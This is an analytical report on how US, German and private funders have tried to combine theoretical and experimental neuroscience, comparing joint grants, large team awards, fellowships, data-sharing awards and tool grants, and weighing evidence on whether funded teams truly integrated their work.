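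The calls give no equivalent instruction for projects funded by NSF. If NSF had paid for the mouse project, the investigators could presumably have sent a new proposal to CRCNS for review by another mixed panel, though their collaboration would no longer have been new. So the choice of funder, which the investigators did not make, could determine what kind of panel reviewed their plan to continue working together.

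## Larger team programs and their conditions

The typical CRCNS grant pays for a modest project in two laboratories. Funders have also tried to combine theory and experiment in teams of three or more laboratories, with much larger budgets, but they have not always required the combination. In its latest call for neuroscience teams, NIH said it would withdraw any application that did not integrate experiments with computation. In earlier calls, it mostly "expected" or "encouraged" such work, so applicants could more easily leave out a theorist.

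### The BRAIN Initiative's team awards

The BRAIN Initiative, a US research effort launched in fiscal year 2014, aims to develop better ways to observe and control brain circuits and to use them to explain how the brain works. Congress gave it a special appropriation, so NIH could spend the money on basic research that did not serve the mission of any single institute. NIH invested about $1 billion in the initiative's circuit research over ten years, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, a review by Bader, Bingham and colleagues at NIH of their own programs. Most of this went to small projects ($384 million) and teams ($403 million).

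NIH offered the first team awards in 2014, and each lasted three years. In 2017 it added a five-year award for larger programs, and in 2018 it made the three-year award exploratory, to prepare teams for larger projects. Teams could also apply directly for the five-year award. By 2023 NIH had made 40 three-year awards, with a median total cost of $1.0 million a year, and 22 five-year awards, with a median of $2.9 million a year. The median for five-year awards is almost twelve times the top of the usual CRCNS range, although it includes overhead and the CRCNS figure does not.

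The exploratory award is particularly useful to a theorist and an experimentalist who have never worked together, because they can each show good results but have no joint results to put in an application. In a call with $12 million for about five exploratory awards, NIH (2020) did not require preliminary data and told reviewers not to penalize risks that come with any new approach. It also asked them whether the work would prepare the team to compete for a larger award. Of the first 17 three-year teams, 59 percent later won a full award.

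### Required quantitative methods, expected theory

According to Bader and colleagues, every award in the circuits programs had to combine behavior in a living animal or person, the changing activity of neural circuits, and quantitative methods. Quantitative methods include both a theorist's equations and the statistics that an analyst uses to find patterns in recordings. A team could therefore meet the requirement without anyone whose main job was to build models.

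NIH wanted more than that, but it used weaker wording for the rest. In the 2020 call, NIH "expected" exploratory teams to integrate experiments with computational and theoretical approaches, and to develop or adopt a "conceptual or quantitative" modeling framework that would drive the experiments. Reviewers had to consider whether the project integrated "experimental, computational, and/or theoretical capabilities". Because of the "and/or", they could answer yes for a project with experiments and data analysis but no theory.

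The rules for full awards were similar. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* call of August 2018 was for five-year teams that recorded from inside the human brain, and a companion call covered other teams. NIH wrote that applicants should base their experiments on a theory or model and offer predictive models among their products. It expected them to use approaches guided by "specified theoretical constructs", but only encouraged quantitative, mechanistic models, and only "where appropriate". It told reviewers that the predictive models could be "quantitative or conceptual". NIH used nearly the same mixture of "expected" and "encouraged" in its 2022 calls, which it summarized on a web page, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *U01 & U19*. (The title refers to NIH's codes for the exploratory and full awards.)

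A conceptual model can be good science without any mathematics. An experimentalist might propose that one type of neuron starts a timing signal and another type stops it, and predict what an animal will do when a laser silences each type. Anyone with the right equipment can test that prediction. NIH may have had a good reason for accepting such models, since a mathematical model of a circuit whose parts nobody has identified can be little more than guesswork. Still, the condition was much better at bringing quantitative skills into a team than at bringing in theorists.

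Suppose the theorist and the experimentalist in the invented project on how a mouse judges ten seconds add a third laboratory that maps the connections between the neurons. The theorist's two competing models would easily meet all of NIH's expectations about theory. But if a statistician replaced the theorist, the team could rewrite the models as a diagram with arrows and probably still qualify.

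### Synergy as a review criterion

NIH also asked reviewers to judge a team's synergy, meaning that its members would achieve together what they could not with separate grants. In the 2018 call, NIH raised synergy in its questions about the program as a whole, its significance and its approach.

A full award paid for two to five research projects plus shared services. The NIH BRAIN Initiative raised the minimum to three projects in 2022. Reviewers scored each project from 1 to 9 and then scored the program as a whole. The program's score did not have to be the average of the project scores, so reviewers could mark down a program whose projects were excellent but had little to do with each other. In CRCNS, by contrast, excellent science could make up for a mediocre partnership.

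The most probing questions were about the individual projects. Reviewers had to consider whether each project was necessary for the program to succeed, and to answer the question "Would the program suffer if the project were flawed?" Applicants would find this test harder to meet by listing complementary skills. In the enlarged mouse project, for example, the modeling is one of three projects. If the experimentalist would make the same recordings whatever the models predicted, a bad model would not harm the program, and a reviewer could point that out.

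But a team that does well on this question is also fragile, because when the recordings depend on the models, a theorist's mistake can waste a year of the experimentalist's work. NIH asked applicants for alternative strategies in case components failed. The safest program would be a set of independent, parallel projects, which the synergy questions were supposed to exclude. Applicants had to describe a program in between, where one project's failure would hurt the others without stopping them.

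Synergy also doesn't require theory. Three experimental laboratories that share an expensive microscope can plausibly claim to interact and save money in ways that separate grantees could not. NIH asked separately whether the program linked "theory and data analysis to experimental design".

Bader and colleagues argue that having to judge synergy changed how reviewers thought. Ordinary study sections, they write, judge applications with a single laboratory's success in mind, whereas reviewers of team applications had to consider what a group could do collectively. As in CRCNS, NIH assembled special panels with expertise in both computation and experiment. Bader and colleagues do not report how often a panel rejected a team of strong laboratories for lack of synergy.

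### Data science cores

NIH required each five-year team to have a data science core, a group of specialists who handled data for all of its projects. In the 2018 call, NIH required the core to provide a reliable service to the team's own projects and to build a prototype system for combining and analyzing their data. Other BRAIN teams would then test and refine the prototype. Applicants had up to six pages to describe the core. Reviewers rated it exceptional, adequate or inadequate, based partly on whether it would use predictive models and analysis tools "for driving experiments", where appropriate.

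A core like this makes data compatible, a job that a pair of laboratories often has to do alone. In the mouse project, the recordings, the connection map and the simulation output would all arrive in different formats. If nobody else has the job of converting them, the theorist may spend months doing it, and by then the experimentalist has moved on to other experiments. A core could let the theorist compare a new recording with both models within days, early enough to affect the next experiment.

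The cores are expensive by CRCNS standards. A core at the University of California, San Diego, received $347,800 in fiscal year 2024, according to *Data Science Core*, AI Analytics' copy of the entry in NIH's grants database. Most entire CRCNS projects could not receive that much in a year. The core is probably part of a BRAIN team award that runs from August 2024 to July 2029.

Bader and colleagues consider the cores highly successful because they solved difficult data problems without taking up researchers' time. The teams formed a data science consortium, which all full teams joined, and its members were less positive. They concluded that the teams should adopt more common standards for organizing, documenting and sharing data and software. Early-career scientists were especially concerned about how to recruit and reward people for data work, since it rarely leads to the publications and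 citations by which neuroscientists judge each other. The same problem could discourage a theorist who spends a year fitting models to someone else's recordings.

### Annual visits and the outside board

CRCNS relies on a standard annual report and a meeting where investigators present their work. Under the 2018 call for full BRAIN teams, an External Advisory Board reviewed each team every year, and NIH planned longer site visits in the second and fourth years. Applicants had to promise to set up the board but could not name its members, because NIH wanted to keep them available as reviewers.

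According to Bader and colleagues, the board consisted of a program officer from NIH or NSF who knew the subject, a scientist from another BRAIN team, and an invited scientist. It was less external than its name suggests, since one member worked for a government funder and another held a grant from the same program. But a scientist who has run a similar team may notice sooner that two laboratories have stopped talking to each other.

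During the visits, the teams assessed their own strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats with the board's guidance. NIH staff also watched for synergy and for disputes about authorship and credit. Such a visit could reveal that collaborators were not working together. For example, if the mouse team's experimentalist had recorded for two years without using the models, a visitor could ask both scientists, and then their students, which experiment the theorist had influenced.

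Bader and colleagues call the visits one of the most valuable parts of the program, but they helped run it and give no example of a visit that led a team to change its plans or lose funding. For many BRAIN awards, NIH could withhold later funding. It committed the first three years at the start and released the last two only after an administrative review. If it funded a five-year team this way, the longer visit in the second year would have come in time to influence that decision.

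NIH also made the awards as cooperative agreements, under which its staff took a substantial part in the work but weren't supposed to direct the research. If a team and NIH disagreed about the science, either could take the dispute to a three-person panel, with one member from the advisory board, one from NIH and one chosen by the other two.

NIH wanted each team to have a director, an internal committee with a member from every component, and a process for resolving disagreements. Bader and colleagues add that program managers were key to coordinating the teams and governing them fairly.

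### The 2026 call

The NIH BRAIN Initiative listed the last deadlines for the 2022 calls as June 2024 for exploratory awards and September 2024 for full awards. NIH then announced that it intended to publish a new team call. *Forecast*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's listing of this announcement, estimated a deadline of 16 June 2026.

NIH opened the *BRAIN Initiative* call for its newly named Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program on 31 August 2026, later than planned. The first deadline is 7 October, with others in June 2027 and June 2028. The call is formally a reissue of the three-year exploratory call, but the new awards can last five years. NIH will review the first applications in March 2027, and the earliest projects can start that July.

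The first round strongly favored teams that had already formed. NIH told applicants to consult its staff at least eight weeks before the deadline but posted the call only 37 days before it, so only scientists who had acted on the forecast could have followed this advice. The forecast had encouraged scientists to start building collaborations, which gave them more warning than most applicants had for the first CRCNS competition.

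NIH made the new conditions much stricter. It will not review an application that has any of these faults:

- fewer than three or more than six PIs;
- more than one specific aim;
- no program manager working at least half-time;
- no plan for early-career scientists to learn from mentors in several laboratories;
- no integration of experimental and computational components.

An administrator can find the first four faults by counting or by checking that a passage exists. NIH staff have to judge the last one themselves, before the scientific reviewers see the application. This gives the rule force, but it also means that staff will probably withdraw only clear cases. An application with a weak connection between its experiments and models will most likely reach the reviewers, who also have to assess integration.

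The limit of one aim is the most original of these rules. NIH applicants normally divide a project into several aims, which a team can easily assign to separate laboratories. In the mouse project, the first aim might be to improve the models, the second to record from the neurons and the third to map their connections. Each laboratory could finish its aim without the others. A single aim might be to find out which of the two mechanisms the mouse uses to time ten seconds, which none of the three laboratories could do alone. NIH explained that "multiple independent aims can hinder true integration". Its neurology institute had tried something similar in an earlier call, NIH (2022), when it ruled out parallel projects and wanted one research plan, one set of aims and a budget without subprojects.

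Applicants could still write one broad aim and divide the work under it as before. To make this harder, NIH also requires a one-page timeline with dates, responsible people and measures of success for each major activity, including "experimental–computational interactions". The mouse team could give a date by which the theorist will help choose the next experiment. The CRCNS rules do not require applicants to be that specific in their coordination plan.

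NIH requires computation, but not necessarily theory. It wants an explanation that leads to predictive, testable hypotheses, and it expects applicants to reach it through theoretical frameworks, predictive models "and/or" advanced methods. A team of experimentalists and data analysts could probably meet those conditions.

The scientific conditions may exclude some theorists. NIH will withdraw applications for projects that study only one or two cell types, or that don't record from populations of individual neurons during the behavior in question. The mouse theorist's models describe when neurons fire but not their types, so the theorist would have to add cell types before applying, whether or not they helped to explain timing. CRCNS is easier for researchers with abstract theories because it lets applicants choose the level of detail.

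The awards are also smaller than the old five-year ones. NIH expects most of them to have direct costs of no more than $1 million a year, and it has up to $8 million a year for as many as five awards. If it makes all five, they will average at most $1.6 million a year, a little over half the median for the earlier full awards. Each PI should generally spend at least 20 percent of a full-time year on the project. NIH no longer requires a separate data science core, but it wants teams to pay for professional data staff.

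Monitoring is lighter too. Teams will check in with NIH staff once a year, in person or online, and can decide for themselves whether to have outside advisers. The awards are ordinary grants instead of cooperative agreements. NIH accepts only new applications under this call, so unless it changes that, a successful team will have to look elsewhere for its next grant, much like a CRCNS pair funded by NIH.

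Encouragement without a special program is much weaker. In *Computational Approaches in Fundamental Neuroscience*, posted in January 2026, NIH "strongly encouraged" partnerships between theoretical or computational investigators and experimental ones. But this was only a statement of interest, with no dedicated money or review questions, and researchers have to apply through NIH's general announcements. Experimentalists can still apply without a theorist, and applications that include one go to an ordinary study section.

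### The Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain

The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, started a comparable effort at about the same time as NIH. In 2012 Jim and Marilyn Simons invited 18 researchers to an inn in Milton, New York, to discuss new projects. Most researchers had studied one neuron at a time, but some of the neuroscientists at the meeting proposed combining mathematical theory, computation and experiment to study large groups of neurons. The Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain began in 2014, and its funding ran through 2025. It involved more than 100 investigators and many students and fellows.

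Alyssa Picchini Schaffer, who oversees the Simons Foundation's neuroscience collaborations, explained the program's purpose in the foundation's *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain*. The foundation wanted theory with deep roots in biology, and experimentalists who really understood the computational approaches. Its account contains no entry rule requiring a theorist or an experimentalist, so on this evidence the program encouraged collaboration rather than requiring it.

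One of its longest projects divided the work among three laboratories. Adam Kohn of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine leads the experiments, Christian Machens of the Champalimaud Foundation leads the modeling, and Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University specializes in data analysis and statistics. For more than ten years they have studied how different parts of the brain interact when an animal sees and interprets something. This requires tracking hundreds of neurons in several areas during the same experiment.

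Earlier researchers usually analyzed such recordings one neuron or one pair at a time, which misses patterns that involve the whole group when there are hundreds of neurons. Yu and his colleagues use dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical methods that summarize the activity of many neurons with a few numbers that change over time. For example, if 200 neurons tend to rise and fall together in three basic patterns, three numbers can describe most of their activity. A theorist can then compare these patterns with those a model produces, which is much easier than matching the model to every neuron.

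The analyst therefore has a distinct role between the experimentalist and the theorist. An experimentalist may not know enough statistics to reduce the data, and a theorist may not know which patterns are real and which are due to noise or the recording method. Yu compares experiment, modeling and analysis to the corners of a triangle. He says the interesting place is "where the data meet the model and we can compare and contrast".

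The project is good evidence that three specialists can divide the work and keep collaborating for a decade. It is weaker evidence that they integrated theory with experiment, because the foundation's magazine-style article gives no example of a model that changed one of Kohn's experiments or a recording that led Machens to abandon a model. Such changes may well have happened many times, but an article for general readers would have little reason to describe them.

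The collaboration also funded the International Brain Laboratory, a group of 22 laboratories that formed in 2017 to record from the entire mouse brain while the mice performed a single task. By 2023 the group had mapped the activity of 300,000 neurons and made the data public. Twelve engineers supported the laboratories and built tools to store and analyze the data, much as a BRAIN data science core does for a smaller team. Bader and colleagues list the group among the five-year BRAIN teams, so it had both private and public money. They also praise its highly standardized management methods.

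The foundation brought all its investigators and fellows together at an annual meeting, which several of them remembered as the highlight of their year. Unlike the CRCNS meeting, it gathered people who had the same funder and worked on closely related questions, so a theorist who attended for several years would have gotten to know many possible collaborators well.

### The Bernstein Network

In 2004 Germany's research ministry launched a major funding initiative for computational neuroscience, which created the Bernstein Network. The initiative was broader than CRCNS and had a more practical aim, which was to help theoretical knowledge reach clinical and technical uses.

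The network, which describes itself as connecting experimental and theoretical scientists, now includes more than 200 research groups and 450 individual scientists from around the world. It expected over 600 researchers at its conference in Frankfurt in autumn 2026. More than two decades after the initial funding, it still gives theorists and experimentalists a place to meet, which a project grant cannot do once the money runs out. But theorists and experimentalists can both belong to such a network without ever working together, so its growth is weak evidence of whether requiring them to collaborate would have produced better research.

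### The written conditions compared

The table sets the BRAIN team awards beside CRCNS.

| Program | Condition | Award size | Length | Monitoring | Route to renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRCNS | Two or more investigators required since 2020; no set mix of disciplines | Usually $100,000–250,000 a year in direct costs | Three to five years in the first call | Annual report and investigators' meeting | Ordinary NIH programs, for projects funded by NIH |
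| BRAIN exploratory team award | Quantitative methods required; integration with computation and theory expected | Median $1.0 million a year in total costs | Three years | Cooperative agreement with NIH staff | Competition for a larger award |
| BRAIN full team award | Quantitative methods and a data science core required; guidance by theory expected; quantitative models encouraged | Median $2.9 million a year in total costs | Up to five years | Yearly review by an advisory board, with longer visits in years 2 and 4 | One competitive renewal, for up to five more years |
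| Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program (2026) | Integration of experimental and computational components required | Mostly up to $1 million a year in direct costs | Up to five years | Annual check-in with NIH staff | None under the current call |

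## Fellowships, shared data and tool grants as alternatives to pairing

Funders have also connected theory with experiment without asking for joint proposals. They have paid theorists to move into experimental laboratories, paid experimentalists to release their recordings in a usable form, and paid for models and software that many laboratories can use.

### Fellowships that moved theorists into laboratories

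In the early 1990s Charles Stevens, then a professor at the Salk Institute, thought neuroscience had too few theorists. He proposed recruiting people trained in mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science and converting them to neuroscience by placing them in experimental laboratories. He took the idea to Hirsch Cohen, a grant officer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which privately funds science and engineering. In 1994 the foundation funded theory centers at Salk, Brandeis, Caltech, New York University and the University of California, San Francisco. According to The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*, the five centers split $7 million over three years, an average of about $470,000 a year each, and Sloan renewed the grants for three more years.

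Some centers hired faculty, but most of the money went to postdoctoral researchers from the physical sciences. Sloan usually supports a new field for only a few years, so Cohen looked for a successor and recruited Jerome Swartz, the engineer who created the handheld barcode scanner. Swartz's foundation became a co-sponsor in 2000 and later took over. The foundation added centers at six more institutions and paid for individual fellowships at several others.

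Because the fellows had separate funding, they had time to learn the biology first, and their hosts risked no grant money. Paul Miller, who directs the Swartz center at Brandeis, told The Transmitter that a scientist who pays a postdoc from a research grant needs "to hire someone who's going to be productive right away". A physicist who has never worked with neurons is rarely productive that quickly. Ann Kennedy, a former fellow who now runs a laboratory at Scripps Research, said the fellowship helped David Anderson at Caltech take a chance on her. Because no experimental grant paid her salary, she also had room to think about problems in the abstract.

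A CRCNS pair has to agree on a question and write a plan before either partner gets any money, whereas a fellow could arrive without a question. In the invented project on how a mouse judges ten seconds, a physicist on a fellowship might spend months watching recordings before noticing that the order in which neurons fire could serve as a clock, an idea nobody could have put in a coordination plan.

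The fellows and faculty also met for several days every summer. The Swartz Foundation counted more than 65 people at the 2003 meeting, including 14 former postdocs who had regular academic positions. One speaker, former Caltech postdoc Paul Kulesa, presented both experiments and models of early development in vertebrates. The foundation had just added a center at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where almost all the theorists were alumni of the program. Participants in the NINDS workshop in 2000 had raised the problem that biology departments offered theorists few permanent jobs, and the alumni's positions were real progress on it. But the foundation had specially invited the 14 alumni, and it did not report how many other fellows had left the field.

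In 2026 the Swartz Foundation told a grantee that it was closing the program because of "financial constraints". The program had supported more than 100 fellows over three decades. The foundation's tax filings show negative income every year since 2012.

People close to the program think it largely achieved its original goal. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor recalled that neuroscientists in the 1990s often complained that theorists were "completely out of touch with experimental data", and said he very rarely hears this now. Miller said that only a handful of places did computational neuroscience when the program began, and that every major research university now probably has a professor with skills in the field.

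This testimony comes from scientists whose institutions hosted centers. Zador and Miller watched the field change, so their accounts of how it changed are fairly convincing, but they are much less convincing about the cause because CRCNS, the Bernstein Network and better recording methods arrived during the same period. Isolating the effect of the fellowships would require comparing the fellows with similar physicists who applied and were turned down.

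### Recordings that theorists can use without a partner

In the early 2000s, theorists who wanted recordings usually had to contact the experimentalists who had made them, as the conference abstract *CRCNS.ORG* (2009) described. Many experimentalists were reluctant to share their recordings because they feared that someone else would use them to publish first. The fear may have been exaggerated, since several participants in a 2007 symposium said they knew of no case of this happening, according to NINDS's account, *The Rhyme and the Reason of Data Sharing*.

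NSF asked researchers what they would share, how much time or money they would need to make it usable, and how they wanted to be credited. In 2008 NSF added data-sharing awards to CRCNS, typically worth $25,000 to $100,000 in total over one to three years. A CRCNS research project could receive that much or more in a single year. NSF funds the data-sharing awards without NIH.

CRCNS funding for data-sharing projects is mainly for preparing and releasing data, software or models, and it is not for collecting new data. Under the 2024 rules, applicants must identify a broad community that needs the resource, explain how they will document it and propose a way to evaluate the project. NSF requires at least two investigators only for research proposals, and it makes the coordination plan optional for data-sharing projects within the United States. A single laboratory can therefore apply, which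 makes this the only part of CRCNS that does not require collaboration.

The CRCNS program also provided the first funding for CRCNS.org, a public repository that opened in 2008. Its early collections included recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and cats, the auditory systems of rats and songbirds, and the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. NSF wanted the repository both to encourage collaboration and to substitute for it, according to an award abstract on Grantome. The agency also paid for three summer courses on how to use the data.

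Reuse of shared data has been very uneven. In *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, De Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023) examined the 111 papers that the repository CRCNS.org listed as based on its data. Other scientists had reused only 28 of its 150 datasets, four of them more than ten times each. The true total is certainly higher, because authors often fail to cite the data they use. For example, scientists use one CRCNS.org dataset to test methods of inferring a neuron's electrical activity from its fluorescence. Google Scholar tracked only five citations for it, but De Vries and colleagues estimated that more than 100 papers had probably used it. The uncounted papers may also be concentrated on a few popular datasets, so reuse could still be uneven.

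The Allen Institute, a private research organization in Seattle, did much better with two large surveys of activity in the mouse visual system. By the end of 2022, 104 papers or preprints had reused the data, with first authors at 50 institutions. De Vries and colleagues, several of whom worked on the surveys, attribute this reuse to the surveys' size, careful documentation, software and tutorials. Producing these took a large team of scientists, engineers and managers, which a laboratory with a $100,000 award can't match. The Allen figures therefore show the demand for good data but not what a typical CRCNS data award will achieve.

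Two of the projects using the Allen data show what a theorist can and can't do with shared data. One group had built a network model in which the neurons that changed their responses most were also the ones most closely tied to the activity around them. It found the same relationship in the Allen recordings, and so tested a theoretical idea without running an experiment. Another group wanted to know why the visual cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, share certain rhythms. The Allen data supported its view that the cortex inherits these rhythms from its input, but the group had to silence the cortex in its own mice to test this more directly.

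The mouse theorist would face the same limit. Public recordings might show whether neurons fire in sequence or their activity climbs to a threshold during a ten-second wait, but not what happens when someone silences those neurons at the moment the models' predictions differ, unless another laboratory had already done that experiment. The Allen Institute's OpenScope project partly solves this problem by letting outside scientists propose experiments that the institute's staff carry out.

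A theorist working alone also has nobody to explain the data. Kenneth Harris of Rutgers reanalyzed recordings that György Buzsáki's laboratory had spent years collecting. The recordings had not answered the laboratory's own question, but Harris and his collaborators got two papers in *Nature* out of them. But Buzsáki was at Rutgers too, so Harris could presumably ask about anything he didn't understand. NINDS noted that in studies of data sharing, the best predictor of a successful collaboration was how close together the people were.

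Data are no longer scarce. DANDI, a newer archive that requires a standard format, holds more than 350 datasets. But Benjamin Dichter wrote in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience’s open-data revolution is just getting started* that comparatively few researchers use them. He blamed lack of awareness, technical difficulty and a culture that values new data more than existing data. Dichter's company has a financial stake in the archive's success, so he has a reason to promote reuse but not to understate how much already happens.

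AI coding agents may remove much of the technical difficulty of reusing shared data. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave two agents the data, code and text of eight mouse studies and told them to convert the recordings to a common format. Each agent tried each study three times. The agents got most steps right, but only 11 of the 48 attempts passed every check, although some of the failures were defensible choices. Newer models still made errors but did better, so reuse is probably getting easier.

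One error is particularly relevant to theorists. An agent averaged the activity over such long intervals that it erased much of the moment-to-moment change, even though its results on the test task improved. The same mistake could erase the difference between a sequence and a climb for the mouse theorist. An experimentalist who knew the recordings would be more likely to notice it.

### Grants for theories, models and methods

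The BRAIN Initiative has a separate program for theories, models and methods, which treats all three as tools for other scientists. Bader and colleagues write that NIH staff designed it not to copy or compete with CRCNS. Over ten years, NIH committed $65 million to the program, or 7 percent of its spending on circuit research.

The most important rule in NIH's current call, *Theories, Models and Methods for Analysis of Complex Data from the Brain*, is that applicants may collect new data only to estimate a model's parameters or to test whether their tool works. If an application proposes any other experiment, NIH staff will reject it before review. Applicants must say where their existing data come from, and NIH lists CRCNS.org as one possible source. The awards last three years, usually with direct costs of $150,000 to $350,000 a year, and NIH expects to spend $6 million a year on up to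 15 of them.

NIH still wants experimentalists involved, but mainly as users of the tool. Each project must work with a group of end users, who evaluate whether the tool is credible and answers the questions it was meant to. Applicants must propose measures for this evaluation and set aside time and staff for it. They also need a plan for sharing the tool, and any software must be transferable so that another team could continue developing it if the original team stopped.

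These conditions are in some ways a better safeguard than a CRCNS coordination plan, because a user who tries a tool on real recordings will soon find out whether it works. But applicants recruit their own users, who may judge the tool too favorably.

The mouse theorist could apply, but would have to explain how the two models might generalize to other behaviors or circuits. The silencing experiment would probably qualify as a test of the models. But if it produced a result that neither model predicted, which might be the most interesting outcome in a joint project, the grant could not fund an open-ended set of new recordings to find out why.

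The program is also easier to defend for methods than for theories. Bader and colleagues measured popularity partly by counting the stars users gave software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The most popular products included software for analyzing images of neural activity and for relating that activity to behavior. Stars are a crude measure because people can star a program they never run. They can also miss a theory that changes how scientists think, since it may not come with software. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can be widely used without leading to another grant or many citations.

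### When a pair is not the best choice

The mechanisms differ most in what a theorist needs at the start, and in whether a model can change the next experiment.

| Mechanism | What the money buys | What the theorist needs first | Can a model change the next experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grant | Work by both partners on one project | A partner and a shared question | Yes, if the partner agrees |
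| Fellowship | A newcomer's time in a laboratory | A willing host | Yes, if the fellow convinces the host |
| Data-sharing award | Recordings that others can use | A question that existing recordings can answer | Only if someone else pays for the experiment |
| Tool grant | A theory, model or method for others | A clear use and willing users | Only to fit or test the tool |

A fellowship is the better choice when theorists and experimentalists don't yet have a question in common. If a funder requires a joint proposal at that stage, it will mostly get pairs who already know each other, or plans invented for the application. But fellowships are slow, and a funder can't know in advance what they will produce. They also depend on laboratories with something worth learning and someone willing to teach it to a newcomer.

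Tool grants make sense when many laboratories have the same problem. If fifty laboratories need a reliable way to identify individual neurons in a recording, funding fifty pairs would be wasteful because each theorist would write similar software. One team could write it and let the others test it. A pair also has little reason to document and maintain its software, because its own experiment can succeed without that work.

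When good recordings are plentiful, paying to make them usable can be far cheaper than paying for new partnerships. The invented mouse project would cost $800,000 in direct costs over four years. If the theorist only wanted to know which firing pattern appears while a mouse waits, and suitable recordings were public, a few months of analysis might be enough. But a pattern can appear in the recordings without the mouse using it to judge time. To test whether the mouse uses it, the theorist needs an experimentalist or a service like OpenScope to interfere with the neurons at a moment the theorist chooses.

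## Whether funded neuroscience teams integrated their work

Under a joint grant, a theorist's model can change the next experiment, but the partners can also divide the money and work in parallel. There is little direct evidence about how often each happened. Evaluators mostly counted grants and papers and collected opinions, none of which is a good measure of whether one partner's results changed what the other did. Grantees said their collaborations were valuable, and many later won more money for similar work. The largest teams wrote papers that other scientists cited heavily.

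### Five signs of integration

The invented project on how a mouse judges ten seconds can illustrate five signs of integration, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Sign | Example from the mouse project | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint authorship | Both scientists sign a paper on timing. | One of them may have supplied only data or advice. |
| 2. A model fitted to the partner's data | The theorist adjusts a model until it matches the recordings. | The experimentalist may never use the model. |
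| 3. A prediction that the partner tested | The experimentalist silences the neurons at the moment when the two models disagree. | The experimentalist may have planned the test anyway. |
| 4. A model or experiment changed by the result | The theorist abandons one model, or the experimentalist records from a different part of the brain. | The change may have been too small to matter. |
| 5. Collaboration that outlasts the grant | The pair apply together again. | They may still be working in parallel. |

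Joint authorship and a fitted model are not enough to count as integration, because an experimentalist could provide recordings and be named as an author without changing how they work. A tested prediction counts if the experimentalist ran the test because of the model. A collaboration that changed the model or the experiment counts almost by definition.

Lasting collaboration is another, imperfect kind of evidence that a team integrated its work. Two scientists who apply together again when nobody requires it presumably found the partnership useful, but laboratories can share grants for ten years without either one changing its plans. Scientists who did change each other's minds may also separate because they have answered their question.

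The fact that grantees integrated their work also doesn't prove that the grant caused them to. No program required Rall and Shepherd to collaborate on the model that led them to propose a new kind of synapse.

Joint papers are the weakest sign of integration but the easiest to count, since a computer can find them in seconds. To find a changed experiment, someone has to compare the proposal with the papers that followed and preferably interview both partners, because scientists often publish only the final version of a model. The evaluator should also choose projects at random, since a funder asked for examples will naturally offer the best ones.

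NIH already has some of the data such a study would need. Bader and colleagues, the NIH staff who reviewed the BRAIN circuits programs, ran scripts over grantees' annual progress reports to find software the grantees had produced. The same reports might mention abandoned models or redesigned experiments, but the staff did not look for those.

### Whether the grants created the partnerships

In April 2005, researchers from 45 of the 49 CRCNS projects then funded attended the program's first investigators' meeting, so the discussions should have included more than the program's keenest supporters. NSF reported that participants in the sessions on collaborative research widely agreed that the program was bringing neuroscientists and quantitative scientists together. They also said it was supporting research that would not have happened otherwise and was very hard to fund elsewhere. One investigator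 was pleased to involve graduate students from other departments.

These scientists were speaking to the agencies that funded them. Program officers from both agencies attended, and the agenda on the web page for the National Science Foundation's *NSF/NIH Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS) Spring 2005 Principal Investigators' Meeting* ended with an hour of "Feedback to Agencies". In its notice for the *Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS) Spring 2006 Principal Investigators' Meeting*, NSF told participants that it would use the information it collected to identify project outcomes and for evaluation. The remark by the NIH reviewer who called a grantee's modeling aims tangential is better evidence that such work was hard to fund outside CRCNS, because the reviewer had no stake in the program, but it is only one case.

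Stronger evidence comes from the Human Frontier Science Program, an international funder of basic life science that hired outside evaluators. Its grants support teams of two to four investigators in different countries for three years. The program doesn't specifically pair theorists with experimentalists, and only about a third of the funded projects in the evaluators' survey involved neuroscience, so the results may not fully apply to CRCNS.

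For *Review of the Human Frontier Science Program's Initiatives 2000-2005* (Langfeldt, 2006), evaluators from NIFU STEP, a Norwegian research institute, surveyed both successful and rejected applicants. Only 1 percent of grantees thought they would have done the same research with the same partners without the grant. A quarter of the ordinary grantees, and 38 percent of those with grants for young investigators, said they would not have done the research at all. The others presumably expected to do some of it, or to do it with different people.

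Among rejected young investigators who had applied as part of a team, 18 percent said they had carried out the project without the grant, compared with 67 percent of rejected applicants for fellowships, which pay one person to train in a laboratory abroad. These numbers are shaky because only 20 percent of all rejected applicants completed the questionnaire, compared with 82 percent of awardees, and the rejected projects may have been weaker. Still, they suggest that a team project depends much more on dedicated money than one person's move to a new laboratory does.

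The CRCNS grants probably did less to introduce the partners to each other. At the 2005 meeting, grantees considered earlier meetings between experimentalists and computational scientists critical to many of the successful applications. One collaboration had grown out of a seminar series. Another investigator described a course taught half by physical scientists and half by biologists. This suggests that the program often funded people who already knew each other. But the grants may have turned those acquaintances into research projects that the partners ran together for several years.

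Besides the gap in training, Goodhill's group at the same meeting thought suitable partners were hard to find because modelers need to understand the data on a specific question very well, so few scientists have the right expertise for a given project. The partners also have to get along. A funder can pay such people to work together, but a call for proposals can do little to increase their number.

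The meetings may have helped somewhat. Washington University in St. Louis hosted the 2012 meeting and made a special effort to bring together researchers who knew each other less well. The 100 scientists who attended gave 29 talks and presented 42 posters. The university reported that attendees considered the meeting a success for sharing results and ideas, but it did not report how many new partnerships resulted.

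About two-thirds of the teams in the Human Frontier survey included at least one existing partnership. Of the 184 lead investigators who answered, 58 percent had worked with some members of their team before, 10 percent with all of them and 32 percent with none.

The proportion of completely new teams rose from 24 percent for the 2000 and 2001 awards to 37 percent for those of the next four years. In 2002 the funder merged its separate programs for brain research and molecular biology, and around that time it began to emphasize the participation of physicists, mathematicians and engineers more clearly. These changes may have encouraged scientists to look for new partners. But the funder also changed its application procedure and award sizes in 2002, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain part of the rise.

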